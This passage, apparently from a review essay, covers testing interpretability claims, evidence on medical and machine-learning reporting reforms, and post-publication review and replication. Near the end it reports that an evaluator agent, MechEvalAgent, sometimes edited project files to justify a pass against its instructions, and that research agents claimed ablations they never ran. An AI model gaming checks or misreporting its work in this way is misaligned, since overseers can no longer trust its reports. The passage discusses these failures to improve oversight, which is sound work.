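To test a grading scheme, researchers could collect claims about such networks, some correct and some wrong but plausible, and give graders the evidence without the answers. They could then pair every correct claim with every wrong one and calculate the concordance index that Gartlehner and colleagues used for medical grades. Suppose there are ten of each, and the graders place eight correct claims and four wrong ones in a high tier and the rest in a low tier. The correct claim has the higher grade in 8 × 6 = 48 of the 100 pairs, and the grades tie in 8 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 44. If each tie counts as half, the index is 0.70, compared with at most 0.58 for the medical grades.

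Nobody seems to have tested a grading scheme for interpretability in this way. Lan and colleagues recommend checking that methods recover known mechanisms in Tracr models before researchers apply them to opaque ones, but this would test the methods rather than the grades. Mechanistic Validity criticises the 87% figure because nobody has calibrated it against circuits known to be correct, but the paper's own tiers haven't been calibrated that way either.

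A grader can look unreliable because it was tested against the wrong answer key, as happened with methods for finding circuits. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model that outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the information and the model fails. Earlier researchers had tested methods that replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the type of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

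Success on planted circuits might not carry over to natural ones. The hardest parts of the name circuit were the backup heads that took over after an ablation, the heads that worked against the right answer and the poorly understood MLP layers. A compiled network has such complications only if its designer adds them. A scheme that ranks claims correctly in networks without them could give a low grade to a real mechanism in GPT-2 because the mechanism has a backup, or a high grade to a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. Designers could make the test more realistic by planting backups and decoy pathways, but they can plant only the complications they already know about.

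Researchers can also check an explanation of a natural circuit by testing predictions derived from it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 detects the repeated name, repeating the other name should lead it to choose the wrong one. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Adding a third mention of "John" instead caused almost no errors. However, they point out that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit. A fair test would have one group predict the model's errors from highly graded explanations, another from poorly graded ones and a third from the model's behaviour alone.

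## Did reporting reforms elsewhere change what researchers claim?

Nobody has yet applied a grading scheme or a disclosure rule to interpretability papers on a large scale, but other fields adopted similar reforms long ago and have measured some of the effects. A reform might have any of three effects without having the others. It might lead authors to report more of what they did, make published results less biased because authors can no longer pick whichever analysis worked, or lead authors to draw more modest conclusions, which is necessary to fix overclaiming.

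### Do checklists make reports more complete?

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), medicine's best-known reporting standard, first appeared in 1996 as a checklist and flow diagram for randomised trials. The latest revision, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan et al., 2025), has 30 items. Authors who follow it say where readers can find the protocol, define each outcome, account for every patient, and separate planned analyses from those added later.

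Item 29 of CONSORT calls for "interpretation consistent with results", which already prohibits overclaiming, but only in one line. Its closest equivalent to a scope declaration was an item on generalisability, which the 2025 revision merged into a general item on limitations. Hopewell and colleagues also warn against using the checklist to score a trial's quality, since a badly designed trial can be fully reported.

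*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than reports in other journals, although only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level. One of the five was in the reporting of allocation concealment, which means keeping the doctor who recruits a patient from knowing which treatment comes next. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

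None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had stricter editors and more careful authors, and "endorse" could mean only that a journal recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors. Three of the five authors also lead the CONSORT group. Hopewell and colleagues accept that the evidence can't prove a causal effect.

A large randomised experiment tested a similar checklist for animal research, called ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments). In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. For half of them, the journal told the authors they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers, before review could continue. The authors, editors and reviewers didn't know an experiment was under way.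 Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then scored the 672 accepted papers.

No paper in either group met the very demanding target of full compliance. The median paper in the checklist group did only slightly better than the median paper in the control group, meeting 39.5% of the relevant items compared with 36.8%.

| What the paper reported | Control | Checklist requested |
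|---|---|---|
| Animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether animals were assigned at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| A sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Blinded assessment of outcomes | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Exclusions of animals | 12.6% | 14.5% |

Only the difference in living conditions was statistically significant after correction for testing 38 items. The rise in reports of random assignment may well be real, but Hair and colleagues didn't test it separately. An author who hadn't randomised the animals could have met that requirement by saying so, but more than half of the papers in the checklist group still didn't mention randomisation. Food and light cycles are easier to disclose because they rarely give a reviewer grounds to doubt the result.

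The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Although the checklist was nominally compulsory, the journal let papers proceed if their authors ignored two requests to complete it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking authors to fill in a checklist that nobody checks, but much weaker evidence against checklists in general.

Stricter versions have done better. Hair and colleagues cite studies of ten Nature journals that required a different checklist at the first revision. Reporting improved more at these journals than at comparable ones. Blanco (2020) ran a randomised trial on 24 manuscripts at BMJ Open. A researcher checked each manuscript in the intervention group for eight important CONSORT items and asked its authors for any that were missing. The revised papers were more complete than those in the control group. By contrast, *Impact of a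 web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a trial in which authors used software to generate a checklist tailored to their study, and reports no clear improvement. Twenty-four manuscripts at one journal is a small basis for a policy, but the pattern makes sense because authors can ignore a general form more easily than an editor's request for one missing fact.

### Does registration make results less biased?

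A complete report can still give a biased result. If researchers measure ten outcomes and emphasise the one that improved, readers may be convinced by an effect that arose by chance. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly record their main outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

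Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin argue that without registration, the researchers might have presented those measures as the main result. They also considered whether newer trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, but the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also help explain the fall from 57% to 8%. Useful new heart drugs may have become harder to find, for example. Kaplan and Irvin required registration before publication, not before the trial began. Their table gives a start date before 2000 for 18 of the 25 later trials, and the US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, didn't open until 2000. Registration could still have restricted how the researchers on those 18 trials reported their results,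 but it can't have fixed their outcomes before the trials started. Registration probably explains only part of the fall.

Registration also does little if nobody compares the register with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they say so. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that the authors hadn't declared. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

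The 58 trials include some with only minor lapses, such as one missing secondary outcome among a dozen. More seriously, 13 of the 67 left out a planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues didn't try to judge whether the changes favoured the treatment.

They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they use their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Journals thus often declined to act even when an outsider had documented a breach of an existing rule. Still, the audit was possible only because the trials had left a dated public record. Nobody could audit a typical circuit paper this way, because there is no record of which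 prompts, ablations and thresholds the researchers first intended to use.

### Agreeing to publish before the results exist

Registered Reports go further than registration. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect data. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome, so researchers have much less to gain from a positive result.

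*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports then published in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Among the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the Registered Reports.

However, authors may choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which often set out to test a disputed finding. But even among those that weren't replications, only about half supported the hypothesis. It's hard to believe that ordinary psychologists are right 96% of the time, so some of the gap must come from selective reporting or selective publication. The comparison can't separate the two, since the format reduces both.

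A retracted paper shows that advocates of reform can also overclaim. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported a replication rate of 86% when four laboratories tested one another's 16 new discoveries. They credited practices such as large samples and preregistration, but the study had no comparison group that worked without those practices, so it couldn't show that they were responsible.

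The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the central claim, although they wrote that they had, and had chosen some outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The 16 findings may still be sound. But the paper can't serve as evidence that preregistration works, and a statement that a study was preregistered means little until someone checks it against the registered plan.

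### Economists disclose their assumptions

Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to copy economists, who routinely name the strategy and assumptions behind a causal estimate. Suppose an economist wants to know whether schooling raises earnings. People who stay in school differ from those who leave, so she might use distance from the nearest college as an "instrumental variable". The method works if distance changes how much schooling people get and affects earnings in no other way. Other economists would expect her to state and defend that assumption.

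Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, examined more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is statistically significant). When p-hacking is common, too many published results fall just past the threshold for significance. The problem was worst in studies that used instrumental variables. It was also bad in studies that compared changes over time between affected and unaffected groups, but milder in randomised experiments. They found no evidence that the problem lessened over time or that revising a paper for a journal reduced it.

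Disclosure evidently doesn't prevent selective reporting, since it persists among economists who use instrumental variables, and they are among the most practised at stating assumptions. A reader can dispute whether distance affects earnings in some other way, but she can't tell from the stated assumption how many other instruments the author tried. Disclosure may still help, because nobody knows how economists would have behaved without the convention. But even if everyone followed Lin and Liu's protocol, a researcher could run many analyses and report the most impressive circuit.

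*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised experiments in 15 economics journals. Preregistered studies showed no meaningful difference in p-hacking from the rest, but those that also had a complete pre-analysis plan, which specifies the outcomes and statistical tests in advance, showed significantly less. A short registry entry can leave nearly every analytical choice open. Researchers who write full plans may also be more careful in general, so the plans may not account for the whole difference.

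In interpretability, "we will look for a circuit for this task" would be the weaker kind of registration. A full plan would specify the prompts, the type of ablation, the measure of faithfulness and the score that would count as failure. Mahale's thousands of analyses of the GPT-2 name task show how much freedom the weaker kind would leave researchers.

### Have conclusions become more modest?

Medical researchers call it spin when a report makes results look stronger than they are. Boutron and colleagues measured it in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). They chose 72 trials published in December 2006 whose main outcome showed no significant difference, because exaggeration is fairly easy to recognise in such trials. Two readers checked each report for spin, such as emphasis on a secondary outcome that had improved.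 They found it in 13 of the 72 titles, and in the conclusions of 58.3% of the abstracts and 50% of the main texts.

CONSORT was already ten years old when those trials appeared, and more recent samples show similar rates of spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of the abstracts of 93 heart trials. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) in allergy and immunology. Specialties and definitions of spin differ between the samples, so they can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the problem has gone away.

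Every trial in the allergy sample was registered. Registration can stop an author from replacing the main outcome, but it doesn't restrict the wording of the abstract's conclusion. Some authors may even rely more on wording once they can't change the outcome. Disappointing results seem to be an important cause of spin. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, 14 of 22 trials with a nonsignificant main result contained spin, compared with 9 of 46 with a significant one.

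It is less certain whether spin misleads experts. In 2014 Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial's abstract with or without spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that the clinicians then rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, reports that spin raised the rating by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatment more highly even though they thought the trial was less rigorous.

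A later experiment by Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, randomised more than 600 Japanese primary care doctors and didn't find the same effect. Overstated conclusions didn't significantly change how beneficial the doctors thought a treatment was, although the doctors considered those conclusions less valid. Clinicians can sometimes recognise an exaggerated conclusion when the numbers are printed just above it. Policy-makers would find that harder with an interpretability abstract, since few people outside the field know what a probe's score implies.

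Attempts to reduce spin have had little success so far. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial at BMJ Open, in which the journal sent some authors short instructions to remove spin from the conclusions of their abstracts. Spin remained in 31 of 54 revised manuscripts in that group and 34 of 54 in the control group. The rate was 6 percentage points lower with the instructions, but the confidence interval ran from 24 points lower to 13 points higher, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

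Ordinary peer review is not a reliable safeguard either. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed the spin in nearly 80% of the papers they read, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin.

One experiment is directly relevant to scope declarations. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) took 30 abstracts with favourable conclusions and added a sentence or two about weaknesses in the evidence, such as small samples or missing studies, using the same categories as GRADE. They then asked 300 clinicians, all of whom had published clinical trials, how confident they were in the results. Average confidence was 4.4 out of 10 with the limitations and 4.6 without, and the confidence interval excluded the one-point fall that the trial was designed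 to detect.

These readers were already fairly sceptical, and less expert readers might respond differently. Yavchitz and colleagues also left the original conclusion directly after the limitations. A reader who saw "limited by small sample sizes" and then "significantly increases the likelihood" may have taken the second statement as the overall conclusion. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by reporting that they tested one small model and then concluding that "language models compute sentiment in a single layer". Putting the limits into the claim itself would be safer.

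### The checklist that machine learning already has

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, began a reproducibility programme in 2019. It encouraged authors to submit code, added a checklist to the submission form, and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half the year before. Only about a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper.

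The rise in shared code is a gain because other teams need the code to rerun an experiment. But sharing was already becoming more common in the field, and there was no comparison group. The programme also measured only whether authors supplied code, not whether their conclusions became more accurate.

NeurIPS now attaches a longer checklist to every paper and rejects submissions without one. Its first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Under the guidance, claims should match the experimental results and indicate how far those results are likely to generalise. The new interpretability proposals include very similar requirements, and authors have been answering such questions for years.

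Authors choose yes, no or not applicable, and add a sentence or two of justification. The paper on automated feature labelling by van der Ben and colleagues includes a completed copy. They answered yes to the question about claims and scope, and wrote, "We put the claims made by this paper in the abstract and introduction". They explained where the claims are, but not whether they match the evidence. They also wrote that they discuss limitations in section 5.

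The paper is more careful than its form. Its limitations section names the single scoring model and the one layer studied in each network, and limits the conclusions to them. A good answer on the form could have copied that sentence, but the authors had little reason to include it. According to the form, answering no is generally acceptable, but reviewers will not look kindly on a no to the question about claims. An author who suspects that her abstract goes too far is therefore unlikely to admit it there.

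Nobody seems to have measured whether claims became more accurate after NeurIPS introduced this question. Joshi and colleagues found overstated wording in papers from years when the checklist was already in use, but only some of those papers went to NeurIPS, so this is weak evidence at best.

Software might help authors answer checklists more carefully. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered NeurIPS authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with their paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and in a survey afterwards, more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful and 70% said they would revise their paper or answers. Some did make substantial revisions. Of 52 reports of problems from authors, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about the assistant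 being too strict.

The experiment had no control group, and people who volunteer to use a checklist assistant probably care more about checklists than most. Goldberg and colleagues also found that they could raise a paper's scores by inventing justifications for its checklist answers. Current models are much more capable and would probably catch more fake justifications, but authors can use the same models to write more convincing ones. This matters less for an assistant that helps authors before submission than for one that decides whether a paper passes.

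### Which reforms make a difference?

Reporting seems to improve more when somebody checks the paper against a form than when a journal only asks authors to submit one. PLOS ONE only asked for the form, and almost nothing changed. At BMJ Open, a researcher identified the missing facts and asked authors for them, and reports improved. The Nature journals' experience also suggests that checking helps. But only the BMJ Open trial was a randomised test of such checking, and it was very small, so this conclusion is reasonable but not established.

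The timing and detail of a commitment seem to matter most for reducing biased results. Under Registered Reports, researchers commit before they know the answer, and the reward for a positive one is removed. In pre-analysis plans, they commit in enough detail for others to check. Registration alone neither removes that reward nor ensures that level of detail, and the COMPare audit found that researchers often departed from their registrations without consequences. Bugaud's procedure for recording predictions before an intervention is similar to a detailed pre-analysis plan, but it doesn't include a journal's promise to publish the failures.

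Short lists are also easier to score. Hair and colleagues' assessors needed 108 questions to score ARRIVE, and on some of them two trained people agreed no more often than chance. Hair and colleagues recommend fewer items, chosen for their importance and tested for agreement. The coders who looked for identification assumptions in interpretability papers had similar trouble agreeing, so a rule about assumptions would need a clearer rubric to be enforceable.

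No reform has yet been shown to make conclusions more modest. Instructions to remove spin had no clear effect, adding limitations did not change readers' confidence, and reports of registered trials still contain a lot of spin. But trials of reforms have so far relied on instructions and added sentences. Nobody appears to have run a large trial in which an editor compares the abstract's main claim with the evidence and withholds acceptance until the two match. That would be the closest medical equivalent of enforcing a claim's grade, and interpretability researchers could run such a trial at a workshop by randomly assigning half of the accepted papers to the extra check.

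## Who would apply the standards?

A conference or workshop can refuse a paper until its abstract matches its evidence, but it has no power over the large amount of interpretability work that researchers publish elsewhere. Many researchers post preprints, public drafts that no reviewer has approved. AI companies publish on their own websites, and researchers inside and outside those companies post results on forums such as LessWrong.

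Informal publication isn't always a problem. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Conmy and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team label some of their forum posts "informal research updates". Readers of these updates know how much weight to give the results, but a later paper can cite a result and leave out the warning.

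Companies sometimes arrange their own reviews. In 2026 Anthropic reported on its website that it had found a kind of mental workspace inside Claude that the model can use for deliberate reasoning. It also published code, a demonstration on open models, and commentaries it had invited from outside experts. One commentator, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. Two others, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, wrote that the report changed while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Many conference papers probably get less scrutiny. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and no outside reviewer could have stopped it from publishing.

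| Where the claim appears | Who can insist on changes first | What outsiders can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Reviewers and conference organisers | The text, and the experiments if the authors share code and the model is open |
| Preprint or forum post | Nobody outside the team | The same |
| Company web page about a private model | The company | The text, and whether the method works on open models |
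| Unpublished company research | The company | Nothing, unless the company gives someone access |

The last row may matter most for safety. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, some organisations, especially the leading AI companies, may not publish all their safety research without better incentives.

### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues want a system that covers everything in the first three rows. They propose an online platform where researchers can comment on a claim at any time, whether or not it has passed peer review.

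Lan and colleagues open with the example of a dispute about networks trained on group operations. A group operation combines two things into a third of the same kind, as when one shuffle of a deck followed by another amounts to a single shuffle. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues published an account of how small networks learn such operations, and the following year Stander and colleagues published one that contradicted it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then brought the two accounts into a single framework. According to Lan and colleagues, both accounts were partly correct, but readers couldn't compare them directly because the teams had used different experimental methods.

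A comment platform could have put a notice of the conflict beside both earlier papers, so that a reader who found only the first would have known its explanation was in doubt. It couldn't have replaced the third team's work, which took new research and resulted in an ordinary paper.

The platform would also collect results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, a missing ablation or an objection to one graph. Researchers already share these in forum comments, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers struggle to find them and the site's owner can delete them. On the platform, each result would have a page with its code and data, and others could continue work that the first researcher had abandoned.

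Guidelines would develop from these pages. Someone might propose that every circuit study run a certain test because that test had exposed a mistake in an earlier paper. Others could point to studies where the test had failed. Professional auditors could consult the argument when writing their own rules, and the community could revise the guideline without waiting for an official new edition.

### Tracing what a claim depends on

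Lan and colleagues want researchers to link each claim to the specific results and assumptions that support it. These links form a dependency graph, so a reader can also look up what supports each of those results and assumptions. By contrast, an ordinary citation points to a whole paper, even if the author relies on only one plot in it.

The GPT-2 name circuit could have a graph like this (the example is invented, but the findings are real):

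1. The claim is that 26 attention heads do most of the task.
2. It depends on the result that the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference.
3. That result supports the claim only if replacing the other heads' outputs with averages is a fair test.

Miller and colleagues cast doubt on the third statement by showing how much the score changes with the type of ablation. A user could mark the link from the second statement to the first as weak, so that people following the claim would learn of the problem without reading the later paper.

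Because researchers won't always agree on what a claim depends on, Lan and colleagues would let them keep personal versions of a graph, copy and change each other's versions, and vote on what the public versions show. Some public versions would accept contributions only from verified experts. This is a sensible way to run a debate, but a regulator who looked up a claim might find several graphs with different answers. Lan and colleagues describe the graphs as a scratchpad for discussion and don't expect any of them to be complete.

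The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues published their proposal. They acknowledge that it depends on active participation, and they hoped to test interest through surveys and workshops. To attract reviewers, they suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, so that reviewers could build a reputation as programmers do on GitHub. But a portfolio helps a young researcher only if employers value it, and employers have little reason to value reviews on a site that few people use.

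### A team that repeats experiments

Second Look Research avoids part of this problem by paying people to check papers. Its founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, argues that volunteers won't do enough. Few outsiders study a paper closely enough to confirm its findings, and an author with 50 papers can't reasonably answer every criticism. Bounties are also hard to organise, because even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing.

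The team has started work. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists the team's fellowship as one of two summer 2026 programmes at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Fellows have posted several replications, including one of a paper on how adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network) exploit overlapping features inside the network. The team also planned to have a part-time student rerun selected experiments whenever a major new model appears, for up to about $5,000 per paper. The team covers all of AI safety, so it spends only part of its time on interpretability.

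The replicators first rebuild an experiment from the paper and see whether they get the same result. Then they look for problems the paper doesn't mention, such as a faulty baseline or an effect that appears in only one family of models. They choose papers based on how influential and recent they are, how much other research depends on them, how likely they are to fail and how much the replication would cost. Because they favour papers that look vulnerable, they would also need to check a random sample to estimate how common failures are in the field.

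Readers of the founding document objected that important findings attract critics anyway, and that AI companies probably replicate a technique before they adopt it. The founder replied that companies don't publish such checks, and that it is a mistake to wait until many people rely on a result to check it. The dispute about group operations gives some support to both sides. Other researchers examined the first account without being paid to replicate it, but their rival account didn't appear until the next year.

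### Rerunning the code automatically

Replication teams are small, and the number of papers is growing quickly. Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. AI agents can now run interpretability experiments. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan said that in 2025 the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to do the experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

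The team's answer is MechEvalAgent, the agent that reran 30 interpretability projects and found reproducibility failures in most of them. It takes a project's plan, code, data and final report, and examines them in three stages:

1. Coherence: it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions.
2. Reproducibility: it reruns the experiment without access to the report, so that it can't simply copy the expected numbers. A separate agent then compares the new results with the old ones.
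3. Generalisability: it tests whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task.

Rerunning the code can expose problems that nobody could find by reading the report. In one project, an AI research agent had studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The rerun gave a better figure, 0.72, but it also revealed that the original code had used only the first 20 examples. The report hadn't disclosed this, and the human judge had missed it.

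Statements about methods can also be false. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes research agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. A disclosure form would not have caught this, because the agents could have made the same false claim on it.

Bai and colleagues also tested versions of the evaluator that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human judges fell from more than 80% to about 45% on average, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each pass-or-fail item. This was partly because the restricted evaluators marked too many items as failed, which makes sense if they couldn't confirm that the code worked. The result suggests that running the code is worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that language models misread papers.

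The agent is less useful for detecting overclaiming. Bai and colleagues say that the failures it missed involved interpretation and scope. In one case, a report presented +0.13 as a neuron's general effect, but the figure came from a single translation task, not the average over all the tasks. Tan adds that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. It could mean that the method works on other tasks, or that the insight holds in other models.

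In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this, and occasionally changed code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Stricter instructions mostly stopped this, and the team also restricted the agent's access to files and tracked every change. Current models may follow such instructions better, but Tan said that the team didn't yet know how to evaluate the evaluator. One option is to plant known errors in some projects and count how many the agent finds.

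### Adding questions to a conference checklist

Lin and Liu would rely on existing institutions by adding their protocol to conference submission checklists. Conferences can reject a paper, which neither a platform nor a replication team can do.

The change would also take little work. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published the proposal by Lan and colleagues in July 2026 with a checklist file attached, so it already has a place for the answers. ICML, another major conference, lists the paper by Bai and colleagues on its website. Conferences are evidently willing to publish proposals for reform, but none seems to have adopted Lin and Liu's.

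If only one conference adopted the protocol, authors who disliked it could submit to another. Several conferences would have to adopt it together, as the medical journals did with CONSORT. Even then, the rule would cover only the first row of the table above. It would have little effect on preprints already online, and none on a company's claims about its own model.

### Standards for company reports

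AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. As with much interpretability research, no conference reviews these reports and outsiders often can't repeat the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, then wrote a standard for the reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

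STREAM has 28 criteria. For most of them, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for giving more detail.

| What the report covers | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | How many questions the model answered | If the company used only part of a test, its original length and how the company chose the questions |
| Meaning of the score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability | Which scores would show this, why, and whether the company decided before running the test |
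| Example question | One question with an answer | Whether the example is typical of the test |

A similar scale would work well for scope declarations in interpretability. A paper could earn half a point for naming the models and prompts it tested, and a full point for also reporting what happened in the nearest case outside that range. Bai and colleagues found that pass-or-fail items worked badly when the evidence was mixed, and half points would help with that.

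McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with empty answers. They avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the company developed a test, and asked instead whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two model reports, then clarified the wording. But like the CONSORT checklist, STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a poor test can get full marks.

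STREAM also allows companies to withhold details that would be dangerous to publish. The company shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. Interpretability researchers could use the same arrangement for claims about private models. When Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is "aware" that some of its actions are transgressive, an outside researcher with access to the model could check which experiments support the word "aware" and whether they included suitable controls. Such checks would cover claims in the bottom half of the table, but only if the company agreed or a regulator required them.

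### What do developers disclose now?

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, think evaluators won't fill in more forms. Their software instead collects published test results from existing databases, combines them with information about each test and model, and shows readers what is missing. It gives no grades and has no pass mark.

They applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing setting was often the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, or the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' included none.

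Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare results on the same metric from more than one organisation in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of those differences may come from legitimate changes in setup, but readers can't tell which without the settings.

These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. The software can count only what reaches its databases, so it may record a temperature as missing even if the developer gave it in an appendix. Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. But they had matching documentation records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median probably describes a benchmark with no record.

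The same approach could show which circuit papers omit the type of ablation or the source of the prompts, without any work from authors. Somebody would first have to build a database of interpretability claims with standard fields. They would also need a way to check what the software extracted, because language models disagreed with one another when they coded the wording of such claims.

### Who gains from a modest claim, and who pays for checking?

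Authors who claim less help their readers but may get less attention. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* observes that even disciplined researchers have an incentive to build a paper around its successes and bury its limitations. A paper claiming that "a probe can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in one model" competes with thousands of others, one of which may claim that models know when they are being tested.

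Companies have mixed incentives. An impressive discovery is good publicity, but a company that uses a deception monitor needs to know whether it works. Its engineers therefore have good reason to test the monitor privately, though the company has much less reason to publish a disappointing result.

The chance of an outside check could change an author's calculation. Suppose an overstated abstract brings a benefit g, a critic exposes it with probability p, and exposure costs the author L. Overclaiming pays if

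g > p × L.

If a replication team checks 20 of the 1,000 papers published in a year, p is 0.02, and the penalty for exposure would have to be 50 times the author's gain. Few authors face a penalty that large. A team that concentrates on influential papers can make p much higher for the claims that others rely on most. One reader of Second Look's plans suggested that its existence alone might lead authors to reveal more from the start. Nobody has tested this, but if it happens, the benefit would take little extra work.

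Someone still has to find time for the checks. The human judges who worked with Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than 3.35 hours for projects by human researchers. If a conference accepted 300 interpretability papers, checking each for 3.35 hours would take about 1,000 hours. Peer reviewers are unlikely to do this work because they are usually unpaid and already short of time. MechEvalAgent needs around an hour for a human-written project, which makes routine checks practical, but people would still have to review the failures it reports and look for the errors of scope it tends to miss.

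Disclosure rules leave most of the work to authors, who already know which prompts and settings they used. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria need only a few sentences. Replication is more expensive, and someone other than the author usually has to fund it. For claims about commercial models, the company could reasonably pay, since it benefits when regulators and customers believe those claims. But if the company also picks the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

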